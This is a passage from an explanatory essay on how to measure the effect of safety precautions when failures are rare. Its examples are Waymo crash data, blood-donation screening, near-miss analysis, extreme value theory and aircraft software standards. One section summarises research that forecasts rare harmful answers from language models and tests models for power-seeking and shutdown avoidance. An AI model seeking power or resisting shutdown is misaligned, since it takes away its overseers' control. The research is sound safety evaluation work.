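| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Head-on, with an airbag inflated | 9 | 13 | could be chance |

Chance cannot explain the differences in injuries or serious injuries. Although there were only three serious-injury crashes, the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 85 to 99 percent, treating the human figure as exact. Detecting such large effects also takes far fewer miles than in Kalra and Paddock's examples. By the formula, an 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would be detectable in less than 4 million miles per group, and a 95 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes in about 43 million. There were too few head-on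 crashes to draw a conclusion, although a one-third reduction in them would be well worth having.

The main uncertainty is whether the human figures are a fair comparison, because nobody assigned trips at random to Waymo or to human drivers. Waymo's researchers limit the human data to passenger vehicles on similar roads, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. They cannot adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. They also assume that police records miss 32 percent of injury crashes and raise the human figure to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

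The method has passed peer review. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, Waymo's researchers first applied it to 7.1 million miles and later to 56.7 million. Insurance claims provide a check with different data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared only with drivers of the newest cars, the reduction was 90 percent, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer vehicles. (Waymo also took part in the insurance study.)

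An independent study reached a similar conclusion but found a smaller effect. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By their count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers.

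This result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade journal. Chance alone makes the reduction uncertain, with an interval of roughly 60 to 75 percent. The researchers could also have misjudged some crashes, but only large errors would reverse the result. If they had mistakenly discarded another 32 driverless crashes, the reduction would still be about 52 percent.

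The results for single cities are less certain. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* lists reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco, and an increase of 4 percent in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies count different crashes over different years and adjust the human figures differently, so both could be right. Still, the gap between them is a reason not to treat any one percentage as the precise size of the benefit.

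Deaths are still too rare to compare. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal data up to the end of 2024. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report from Arizona, describes one in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles would bring about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, so a record that good would be weak evidence of an improvement. (The national rate is itself a poor benchmark, since it covers freeways and rural roads.)

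Suppose that Waymo's cars have a true death rate one-fifth that of human drivers. Over about 580 million miles, roughly twice the distance Waymo has driven so far, human drivers would be expected to cause 6.3 deaths and Waymo's cars about 1.3. Two deaths or fewer would then be evidence, at the usual 5 percent level, that the cars' death rate is lower, and the cars would have an 87 percent chance of that result. It may be reasonable to infer fewer deaths from fewer serious injuries, but this assumes that the cars prevent both to a similar degree, which the crash counts cannot yet confirm.

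### The next improvement to a driverless car

These comparisons measure the benefit of replacing a human driver with Waymo's system, not the benefit of adding one more precaution to that system, such as another sensor or a software update. The baseline for measuring an added precaution is Waymo's own crash rate, which is much lower than that of human drivers.

Suppose that an update halves the number of injury crashes, and that Waymo installs it in a randomly chosen half of its fleet. At the current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the comparison needs about 70 million miles in each half. Waymo's total rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later, and at that pace the comparison would take eight or nine months. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer, with three in those 271.3 million miles. Detecting a halving of those would need over 4 billion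 miles in each half and take more than 40 years, even though the same fleet's record easily shows an advantage over human drivers.

### Before-and-after comparisons

Often there is no group without the precaution, so researchers can only compare failures before and after it was introduced. A fall in failures may then have other causes.

A fall in harm after a precaution is introduced may be part of a trend that began earlier. Kalra and Paddock report that the American road death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. A road-safety campaign that began in 1994 and had no effect would still have coincided with this 37 percent fall. The oximetry study for low-income countries likewise rejects the before-and-after evidence on oximeters because changes over time unrelated to oximetry could account for the results.

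Other changes may coincide with the precaution. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities while it worked on how its cars handle construction sites. If it had also updated its software that month, a later fall in its crash rate could have come from the update or from the change of roads. The rules for counting crashes can change too. Teoh and colleagues note that since June 2025 federal regulators have used a reporting threshold closer to the one for human drivers. Most reports under the old rules described very minor incidents, so the number of reported crashes could drop sharply then even if the cars drove as before.

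People also tend to add precautions just after an unusually bad period, and the next period will probably be better whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Imagine 100 factories, each with an average of two accidents a year that occur at random. In a typical year, about five factories will have five or more accidents, and those factories will average 5.4. If they then put up a safety poster that has no effect, they will average two accidents the following year, and the poster will seem to have prevented 63 percent of their accidents.

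The rarer failures are, the more likely a useless precaution is to appear to have worked. If a plant has one serious failure every ten years on average and adds a precaution after each one, it has a 90 percent chance of getting through the following year without another, even if the precaution does nothing. For a plant with one failure every thousand years, the chance is 99.9 percent.

Analysts can correct for this if they know how much similar sites differ. Suppose that the true accident rates of a group of sites have mean m and variance v, and that they follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for such rates. After a year with x accidents at one site, the number to expect there the next year, with no new precaution, is

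m + (x − m) × v ÷ (v + m)

If the sites' true accident rates have a mean of two and a variance v of one, the expected number of accidents in the year after a bad year with six is 3.3. A fall from six accidents to three is therefore about what one should expect if nothing is done. If all the sites have the same true rate, v is zero and the bad year provides no information about the next one.

A comparison group removes more of these problems, because a trend or a new counting rule should affect both groups. Suppose that failures fall from 50 to 30 at sites with the precaution and from 50 to 40 at similar sites without it. The precaution's apparent effect shrinks from 40 percent to 25 percent. The result is also less precise, because chance affects all four numbers. The 95 percent interval runs from a reduction of 59 percent to an increase of 39 percent, so 170 failures are too few to show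 whether the precaution helped. The sites without the precaution must also have had an equally bad year beforehand, or regression to the mean will still make the precaution look better than it is.

An organisation that intends to install a precaution everywhere can still make a fair comparison by installing it at sites in a random order and using the sites still waiting as the control group. This method requires observing as many failures as any other comparison, and it has to start before every site has the precaution.

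## Counting interceptions and near misses

Some precautions stop dangerous events one at a time, so people can count them. When a new precaution acts after all the existing ones, it stops only events that the others missed. Counting these interceptions is the best way to measure what one more precaution adds to a safe system, because it doesn't require failures or a control group. Blood services have been doing it for more than 25 years.

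### What a new blood test catches

Blood centres have long screened donations for HIV and hepatitis C by looking for antibodies, which the body makes in response to a virus. Antibodies take time to appear, and until they do, infected blood can pass the test. In *Infectious Disease Screening*, Crowder, Steele and Stramer describe how American blood centres shortened this period. In 1996 they added a test for the HIV protein p24 that detects an infection six days earlier than the antibody test. In 1999 they added nucleic acid testing, which looks for the virus's genetic material and detects infections earlier still. To save time and money, laboratories pooled samples from 16 to 24 donations and tested them individually only if the pool was positive.

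Stramer, Glynn and colleagues (2004), in *Detection of HIV-1 and HCV Infections among Antibody-Negative Blood Donors*, counted the infected donations that nucleic acid testing caught in its first three years. Among 37,164,054 donations, it found 12 that contained HIV but had passed the antibody test, or one in 3.1 million. For hepatitis C, it found 170 among 39,721,404 donations, or about one in 230,000.

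Twelve interceptions give only a rough estimate of the HIV rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.56 per million donations, but comparing outcomes would have been far harder. Stramer and colleagues cite estimates that the new test reduced the risk of HIV by a quarter, from one in 1.5 million units of blood to one in 2 million. By the formula for comparing two equal groups, detecting that reduction would take about 330 million donations in each group, or nearly 50 years of American blood collection in total. In such a comparison, the precaution's effect has to stand out from the chance variation in all the failures it doesn't prevent, which an interception count leaves out.

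Blood centres would have discarded some of these donations even without the new test. Two of the 12 donations with HIV also tested positive for p24, so the new test alone caught ten. Of the 156 donations with hepatitis C that had full records, the centres would have discarded 51 for other reasons, mostly because the donor had raised levels of a liver enzyme. The remaining 105 amount to one in 350,000 donations.

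An older precaution can also lose its value when a better one is introduced. The p24 test worked as well after 1999 as before, but it found no infections that nucleic acid testing had missed, and the US Food and Drug Administration allowed blood centres to drop it.

To estimate the infections prevented, Stramer and colleagues multiplied the catch rate by the 13.6 million donations collected each year and by the 1.45 blood components that an average donation yields. For HIV, this gives

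0.27 × 10⁻⁶ × 13.6 million × 1.45 ≈ 5 infections a year

The interval around the catch rate gives a range of about 3 to 10. For hepatitis C, the estimate is 56 a year. The calculation assumes that every component from an infected donation would have infected someone.

### Estimating what the test still misses

An interception count doesn't include infected donations that get through. aidsmap, an HIV news service, describes the first reported case of HIV transmission through blood that had passed pooled nucleic acid testing, from a man who donated in August 2000. Such cases are too rare to count, so blood services calculate the residual risk instead:

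residual risk per donation = rate of new infections among donors × undetectable period in days ÷ 365

The undetectable period is the time during which a donor is infectious but the tests cannot yet find the virus. JPAC's *Estimated residual risk for HBV, HCV and HIV* (2025), from the committee that advises the UK's blood services, gives the figures for 2022 to 2024. Nine repeat donors acquired HIV in about 2.3 million person-years, a rate of 0.39 per 100,000. With an undetectable period of nine days, the residual risk is

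0.39 × 10⁻⁵ × 9 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.10 × 10⁻⁶

or one undetected infectious donation in about ten million. No repeat donor acquired hepatitis C in those years. JPAC did the calculation as if one had, and reported a risk below 0.01 per million. The rule of three would allow for three infections and give an upper limit of 0.014.

A better test shortens the undetectable period, so its benefit is the infection rate multiplied by the days saved. *Evolution of Blood Safety in Switzerland over the Last 25 Years* puts the undetectable period for HIV at 22 days with antibody tests, 11 days with early pooled nucleic acid testing, and 6 days with a sensitive test of each donation separately. The table applies these periods to the British infection rate and to a much higher one from *Residual risk of HIV, HBV, and HCV transmission through blood transfusion*, which covers the Borgou region of Benin. (The Benin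 rate comes from only two new infections, so it is very uncertain.)

| Test for HIV | Undetectable period | Missed per million donations at the UK rate | Missed per million at the Benin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibodies only | 22 days | 0.24 | 3.6 |
| Pooled nucleic acid testing | 11 days | 0.12 | 1.8 |
| Individual nucleic acid testing | 6 days | 0.06 | 1.0 |

At the UK rate, moving from pooled to individual testing would prevent one undetected HIV-infected donation in about 19 million. The UK collects about 1.7 million donations a year, so the change would prevent about one every 11 years. Nobody could measure a benefit this small by following patients, but the formula gives a reasonable estimate.

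The American catches provide a check on the formula. If the risk estimates cited by Stramer and colleagues are right, the rate of catches by nucleic acid testing should equal the risk with antibody tests alone minus the risk that remains once nucleic acid testing is added. For repeat donors, this difference is 0.17 per million donations for HIV and 3.1 for hepatitis C. The observed rates were 0.18 and 2.8. The agreement on HIV is partly luck, since there were only five catches among repeat donors, but the hepatitis C rate is based on 79.

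Researchers can also use the catches to estimate the misses. *A new strategy for estimating risks of transfusion-transmitted viral infections* (2005) used catches from 37 million American donations to estimate how often donors became infected, and the virus's growth in the blood to estimate the period when an infection is undetectable. If a new test halves that period, as in the first step of the Swiss figures, it should catch about as many infected donations as it still misses. Twelve HIV catches would then suggest about twelve misses. The estimate of one in 2 million implies about 19, which is close, given how few cases there were.

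The formula works only if the infection rate is stable and the length of the undetectable period is known. JPAC does not routinely apply it to hepatitis E because neither condition holds. Earlier estimates for whole blood in England ranged from 23 to 46 missed infected donations per million in different years, assuming that the virus is undetectable for seven days. These estimates double if the period is 14 days.

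Residual risk can also fall without any improvement in the tests. AJMC's *Overall Incidence of HIV in Donated Blood Declined* (2025) reports a study of 43.2 million American donations from 2017 to 2023. The estimated HIV risk fell from one in 3.3 million donations before May 2020 to one in 5.0 million afterwards. Both figures imply an undetectable period of about nine days, so the improvement came from fewer new infections among donors. In 2020, blood centres had relaxed a precaution by cutting the wait to donate after high-risk behaviour from twelve months to three. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the shorter wait made blood safer.

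For the same reason, the number of catches is a poor measure of a test's quality. *Seronegative hepatitis C virus infection in Polish blood donors* describes 126 extra catches between 2000 and 2016. These became less frequent even though the tests became more sensitive. The American Red Cross' tests for West Nile virus found 277 infected donations in 2012 and 35 in 2019, according to its *Tracking of Donation Reactivity*. The absolute benefit of screening depends on how many donors are infected, which can change a great deal from year to year.

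### When a catch is a prevented harm

Counting interceptions as prevented harm requires knowing which ones are real and how often they would have caused harm. Stramer and colleagues had good evidence that their interceptions were real. They counted a donation only if a different genetic test, another sample, or a later test of the donor confirmed the infection. Eight of the 12 donors with HIV took part in follow-up, and all eight developed antibodies within six weeks. There was also direct evidence that some of the interceptions would have caused harm. Early in the programme, before the Red Cross held back all blood components until the results arrived, a donor with hepatitis C and no antibodies infected a patient who received his platelets.

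The evidence is weaker for a hepatitis B screen that the UK introduced in 2022, which looks for an antibody that shows past exposure to the virus. NHSBT's *Safe supplies 2024 annual review* reports that British blood services withdrew 1,875 donors in 2024 because of this screen and found viral DNA in three of them. JPAC's *Collection of plasma for fractionation from donors who are anti-HBc positive* (2026) puts the totals up to the end of 2024 at just over 5,000 donors turned away and 32 with hidden infections. Counting all 5,000 as dangerous could overstate the benefit more than 150 times, but counting only the 32 could understate it, because the screen is meant to exclude donors who may carry too little virus for standard tests to detect.

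Some confirmed catches are harmless too. Lewin (2025) argues in *Is HBsAg screening still necessary for Source Plasma* that most donors who test positive for a hepatitis B surface protein but negative in pooled nucleic acid testing are not infectious. In some, viral DNA has become part of their own DNA and produces a shortened form of the protein but cannot make new virus.

In other settings, adding a check may weaken the checks before it. Suppose a factory hires a second inspector to examine parts that the first has passed. If the first inspector becomes less careful as a result, the second will catch some defects that the first would otherwise have found. The interception count then overstates the benefit of the second inspection.

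### Not all near misses are equally dangerous

Many precautions leave no interceptions to count. A speed limit or a training course makes dangerous events less common, and nobody can list the ones that didn't happen. Safety managers often count near misses instead, meaning events that could have led to an accident but did not. These are much more common than accidents, so a change in their number is easier to detect. But what matters is how likely each kind of near miss is to become an accident:

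accident rate = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + …

Here, f is how often a type of near miss occurs, and q is the chance that a near miss of that type becomes an accident. Suppose trains on a railway run past red signals 1,000 times a year. Usually they stop within a few metres, but sometimes they run on towards a junction.

| Type of overrun | Number a year | Chance of a collision | Expected collisions a year |
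|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within a few metres | 990 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |
| Runs on towards a junction | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |

A campaign to make drivers brake earlier prevents 500 of the short overruns, which halves the number of near misses but reduces the expected number of collisions by only half a percent. An automatic brake at the junctions that prevented five of the long overruns would reduce near misses by only half a percent, but expected collisions by almost half. A precaution can also prevent accidents without changing the number of near misses, if it makes each one less likely to end in an accident.

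A fall in near misses is good evidence of fewer accidents only if the near misses that became rarer were dangerous. Pulse oximetry may be a case where they were not, since it made low blood oxygen less common without a visible fall in complications. The count also depends on reporting. If a railway encourages drivers to report every overrun, recorded near misses may rise while the true number falls.

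The hard part is estimating q, the chance that each type becomes an accident. If accidents almost never happen, there are too few to estimate q by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates it instead in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which reviews events at working nuclear plants. Analysts start with a model of the combinations of failures that could damage the reactor's core. They treat the equipment that failed in the event as failed, give the rest its usual failure probabilities, and calculate the chance of core damage. The event counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

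Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. Core damage would then require both the other generator (one chance in 50) and a steam-driven pump (one in 100) to fail, so the chance of damage is one in 5,000. Engineers can repeat the calculation with a new precaution included. A portable generator that fails one time in 20 would reduce the chance to one in 100,000. Engineers can estimate how much core damage the portable generator would prevent by doing this for every recorded event and adding up the reductions.

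Unlike a plain count, this gives dangerous events more weight than trivial ones. But the estimate's accuracy depends on the model's. If bad fuel stopped the first generator and the second uses the same fuel, the second may have one chance in five of failing. In that case, the event was ten times more dangerous than the analysts calculated, and a portable generator that also uses the bad fuel may not help.

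### Extrapolating from near misses to accidents

When near misses differ only in how close they came to an accident, analysts can use them to estimate the accident rate. Traffic researchers do this at junctions by measuring the time between one car leaving a spot and another reaching it. A gap of three seconds is routine, a gap of half a second is a near miss, and a gap of zero is a collision. A few days of filming may show many short gaps and no crashes, so the researchers extend the pattern of short gaps down to zero to estimate the crash rate.

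Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, suggests what shape the pattern should have. For a wide range of distributions, the values beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow approximately the same family of curves. The chance that an event beyond the threshold goes at least a further distance y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0

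where σ sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) controls how quickly extreme events become rarer. Suppose that a junction has 200 gaps of less than one second in a year, and that these are on average 0.15 seconds below the threshold. A crash is a full second below it. The expected number of crashes depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Expected crashes a year | Average time between crashes |
|---|---|---|
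| −0.1 | 0.018 | 55 years |
| 0 | 0.25 | 4 years |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 15 months |

With 200 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the researchers could not reliably tell these three cases apart. Their estimate of the crash rate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more even if the theory fits the junction perfectly.

The relative effect of a precaution may be easier to estimate than the crash rate itself. If new road markings reduce the short gaps from 200 a year to 100, chance is a very unlikely explanation. With one crash every four years, detecting a halving from crash records alone would take almost 190 years with the markings and as long without them. But the halving of short gaps implies that crashes will also halve only if the markings reduce gaps of every length by the same share. If they mostly affect drivers who would have stopped in time anyway, the benefit will be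 smaller.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies extreme value theory to language models, AI systems that generate text in reply to queries. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may send it billions a day, so a behaviour that never appears in testing can still appear in use.

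A language model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that it refused in testing may have a one in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, or a one in a billion chance. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It can measure how close a query came to producing a failure, much as the gap between two cars measures how close they came to colliding.

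Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten queries with the highest scores. They plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line. Extreme value theory predicts such a line if the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of its three standard types. They then extend the line to forecast how bad the worst query would be in a much larger set.

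For example, suppose that the worst of 100 queries has one chance in 22,000 of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has one chance in 150. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 10 and 5. If the straight-line trend continues, this number halves with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.5 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.25 for the worst of 100,000, which are chances of about 8 percent and 29 percent. Testers who saw no harmful answers in 1,000 queries could therefore still predict that the worst of 100,000 would get a harmful answer more than a quarter of the time.

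To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value. In most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many complete answers.

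The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. Some of the others must have been very far off, since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the queries instead of just the worst ones, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme value method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

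Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from a set of up to 500,000 queries. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer, because many small chances add up. With 1,000 test queries, the average error in the forecasts was a factor of about 20.

In a more realistic test, they sampled complete answers from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of dangerous information. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. They also applied the method to choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using multiple-choice questions and 100,000 sets of background instructions. These forecasts were fairly accurate, but a model may act differently when it can act freely than when it answers multiple-choice questions.

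A developer could use these forecasts to compare a model before and after adding a safeguard, even if neither version fails during testing. The developer could probably detect a thousandfold reduction in risk, but would not detect a halving by forecasting each version separately, because the errors are much larger than the effect. Running the same queries through both versions should help, since the choice of queries would then affect both forecasts similarly.

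Jones and colleagues tested the method on deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the evaluation set. They expect it to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six powers of ten, twice as many as they tested. In a related experiment on choosing which model should write test queries, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew the further they extrapolated.

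### When severe events have different causes

Extrapolation assumes that severe events come from the same process as mild ones. At a junction, most short gaps may involve alert drivers who misjudge each other's speed and then brake. A driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake, and may cause a crash without having had a near miss there. If most crashes happen this way, a crash rate estimated from short gaps will be too low, and a precaution that helps alert drivers may prevent few crashes.

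Language models have the same problem. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and deployment queries from the same source, and did not study what happens when the two differ. They note that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model's behavior, and that people may start using the model in new settings.

Even without such a change, a small test can miss a separate cause. Suppose that one query in 50,000 contains an unusual phrase that always produces a harmful answer, while every other query is almost perfectly safe. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of missing the phrase. The ten highest scores then come from ordinary queries, and the line through them gives a reassuring forecast. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the phrase has an 86 percent chance of appearing at least once.

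## Repairing faults and tightening development standards

When programmers repair a fault that testers found, they know what they removed. But the benefit of the repair depends on how often the fault would have caused a failure, and in a program that seldom fails, most of the remaining faults would hardly ever cause one. Developers can also follow a stricter standard to try to keep faults out of a program, but then they don't know which faults the extra work prevented, or whether it prevented any.

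### Why each repair does less than the last

Suppose a program has three faults. On average, one causes a failure every 100 hours of running, another every 10,000, and the third every million. Testers will probably run into the 100-hour fault within days, and removing it prevents 99 percent of the program's failures. The 10,000-hour fault will take them about 14 months to find, and the million-hour fault more than a century. Testers tend to find frequent faults first, so later repairs require more testing and prevent fewer failures.

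Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this pattern with failure data from testing a command and control system. The times in the table are in units of running time.

| Failures so far | Total time on test | Estimated mean time to the next failure | Time on test ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

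The returns from testing fell quickly. If each unit of testing had kept reducing the failure rate by the same amount, the last column would have stayed constant. In the full data, the ten repairs after the 40th failure took 3,709 units of testing and reduced the failure rate by 0.80 failures per 1,000 units. The ten repairs after the 120th failure took almost five times as much testing and reduced the rate by only 0.17, so each unit of testing produced about 1/23 as much improvement as it had after the 40th.

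These estimates come from a reliability growth model, a formula that predicts a program's future failures from the times between past failures as repairs continue. Littlewood and Strigini say that no single model works for every program, but that developers can learn which to trust by comparing each model's earlier predictions with what happened next. The predictions are often accurate for modest reliability goals, so engineers can measure the benefit of repairs as long as failures keep occurring.

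Butler and Finelli asked how long this process would take to produce an ultrareliable program. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs, one of which, A1, failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.077 percent after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of A1's failure probabilities, which assumes that each fault shows up about a quarter as often as the one before. To meet the requirement of one failure per billion ten-hour missions, programmers would have to remove 23 faults. The 23rd would cause a failure on about one input in 10¹⁴, and at ten inputs a second, testers would need 340,000 years to find it.

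The line is based on only six points. It implies that each repair reduces failures by three-quarters, but A1's last few repairs each reduced them by only about a third. If every repair reduced failures by a third, the search would take even longer. The last fault that programmers had to remove would cause failures at most one and a half times as often as the requirement allows, so finding it would take at least two-thirds of the 1.14 million years needed to test the requirement directly. The straight-line method gives estimates of 45,000 to 680,000 years for the other five programs.

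### When a repair is as likely to harm as to help

Those estimates also assume that every repair works. In practice, a repair may introduce a new fault. If λ is the failure rate due to the old fault, q is the chance that the repair introduces a new one, and μ is the average failure rate due to a new one, then

expected reduction in the failure rate = λ − qμ

A fault that causes a failure every week is worth repairing even if the repair is certain to introduce one that causes a failure every year. Repairs are harder to justify when faults are very rare. As mentioned earlier, data that E. N. Adams published in 1984 showed that about a third of the faults in some large systems caused errors only once in 5,000 years. If a bad repair typically causes one failure a year, repairing one of these faults does more harm than good unless fewer than one repair in 5,000 goes wrong.

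As programmers work through the frequent faults, λ falls, but there is no reason for qμ to fall with it. Eventually the two are equal and the average repair achieves nothing. Littlewood and Strigini, again citing Adams, describe this stage in some large systems. When a fault has just caused a failure, the programmer has some evidence that λ is not tiny. Without that evidence, it may be better to leave alone a fault found while reading the code. This is hard to accept if the fault could kill someone, but repairing it would then require especially thorough testing, because any new faults could kill someone too.

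Makers of mechanical products keep the risk of a bad change low by redesigning one weak part at a time and testing the new part separately. Littlewood and Strigini think this can work for software only when the parts affect each other in simple, well-understood ways, for example because critical functions run on separate hardware.

### Software levels and what they require

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178, published by RTCA, an American aviation body. DO-178B appeared in 1992, and DO-178C replaced it in 2011 with few changes to the core text. The standard has five levels, from Level A, for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure, to Level E, for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's capability or the pilots' workload. Developers have to meet more objectives at the higher levels. The objectives include reviewing the software's requirements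 and checking that the program always finishes its tasks in the time available.

DO-178C has 26 objectives for Level D, 62 for Level C, 69 for Level B and 71 for Level A, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014). *DesCert* (2022), which describes a project to make certification cheaper, calls the work of meeting them the most expensive part of developing safety-critical software. It would therefore be useful to know how many failures each level prevents, but DO-178C explicitly warns that a software level does not imply a failure rate.

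IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that each level is a target for the probability of a dangerous failure. Level 4, the strictest, sets the target between one failure per hundred million hours and one per billion hours for equipment in continuous use. The standard also recommends development activities for each level, but a developer can carry out all of them and still not know whether the software meets the target.

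Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, finds little evidence that safety integrity levels are valid in all the ways engineers use them. For example, IEC 61508 allows developers to combine two independent versions of a function at one level and claim the next level up, but Graydon knows of no evidence that this is right wherever the standard applies. He also mentions anecdotes about developers who shop around for lenient assessors, in which case the same level could mean different things for different products. Fusani (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, objects more generally that researchers have not studied enough how the software development process affects the product.

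An annex to IEC 61508 offers another route for existing software with a long history of use. Daniels and Tudor (2022) show in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that claiming level 4 for continuous operation with 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure. This figure again follows from the rule of three, and it provides no evidence about the activities that the standard recommends.

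### Comparing Level A with Level B

In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, the engineer Dewi Daniels (2014) looked for evidence that the standard's levels make a difference. He reports that there were no public data on the defect rate of Level A software, on differences between the levels, or on the effect of any single objective. The closest evidence he found was a 2003 article by Andy German on static analysis of software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Static analysis examines a program's code without running it and flags anomalies that may be mistakes. German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B.

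This is weak evidence that the stricter level is useless. Levels A and B share nearly all their objectives, at least in DO-178C, so even a large benefit from the standard as a whole might not show up in this comparison. Comparing Levels A and D would be more informative. Developers also reserve Level A for the most critical functions. If these are harder to program, equal anomaly rates could mean that the extra work compensated for the difficulty. And as with the oximetry trial, a real effect could fail to reach statistical significance if there were too few programs.

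The number of anomalies was also a poor guide to failures. The best programming language in German's study, a restricted form of Ada called SPARK, had one anomaly per 250 lines, or 400 in a program of 100,000 lines. If each regularly caused a failure, aircraft would be unusable. Most must be harmless or almost never take effect, but they count the same as the few that matter. Static analysis also cannot detect that the designers asked for the wrong thing when the program does exactly what they asked.

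### The service record and the Boeing 737 MAX

The record of aircraft in service looks much better. When Daniels wrote, more than 22,000 certified jets were flying, and nobody had attributed the loss of a jet carrying passengers to software failure. He found this comforting but surprising. He also worried that, because nobody knows why the standard works, companies trying to cut costs might drop an objective that matters.

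In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini criticised the approach behind DO-178, arguing that guidelines for good practice gave far less assurance than aircraft needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that the standard has since proved sufficient over nearly 30 years of service.

The record is good evidence that the software is safe, but much weaker evidence that the standard made it safe. A fleet of 22,000 jets, each flying 3,000 hours a year, flies 66 million hours annually. If aircraft with DO-178B software have flown ten times that many hours without such a loss, the rule of three puts the rate below 4.5 losses per billion flight hours, for all of an aircraft's software together. However, Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that careful developers might both follow the standard and write safe software, without one causing the other. At a workshop they organised in 2014,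 several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

Pilots also deserve some of the credit. Daniels describes a Boeing 777 that went out of control when a unit supplying flight data failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally, so the incident does not appear among the losses. Daniels sees growing evidence that crews are becoming less able to cope when automation fails. If he is right, the same software could have a worse record in future.

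Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, test the claim more directly. In Daniels and Tudor's account, a sensor that measures the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air failed, and software called MCAS responded by applying full nose-down trim. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor therefore describe the safety record more narrowly than Daniels did in 2014. They say that nobody has attributed the loss of a passenger aircraft to DO-178B software failing to implement its requirements correctly.

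The narrower wording is a fair way to judge DO-178, which is meant to make programs match their requirements. It was not invented to excuse the 737 MAX, since Daniels had already written in 2014 that most software-related incidents came from unsafe requirements. But a passenger is in equal danger whether the mistake is in the program or in its requirements. After the 737 MAX, the record does not support the broader claim that software developed to this standard doesn't contribute to fatal crashes.

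If Daniels and Tudor's account is right, even perfect compliance with every Level A objective would not have prevented these crashes. They describe similar mistakes in earlier accidents, such as the one in Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 overran the runway after its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the weakness lies in the requirements. In absolute terms, better requirements could prevent some losses of a kind that has already occurred, but there are no recorded losses that stricter rules for writing code would have prevented.

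### Confidence that a program has no faults

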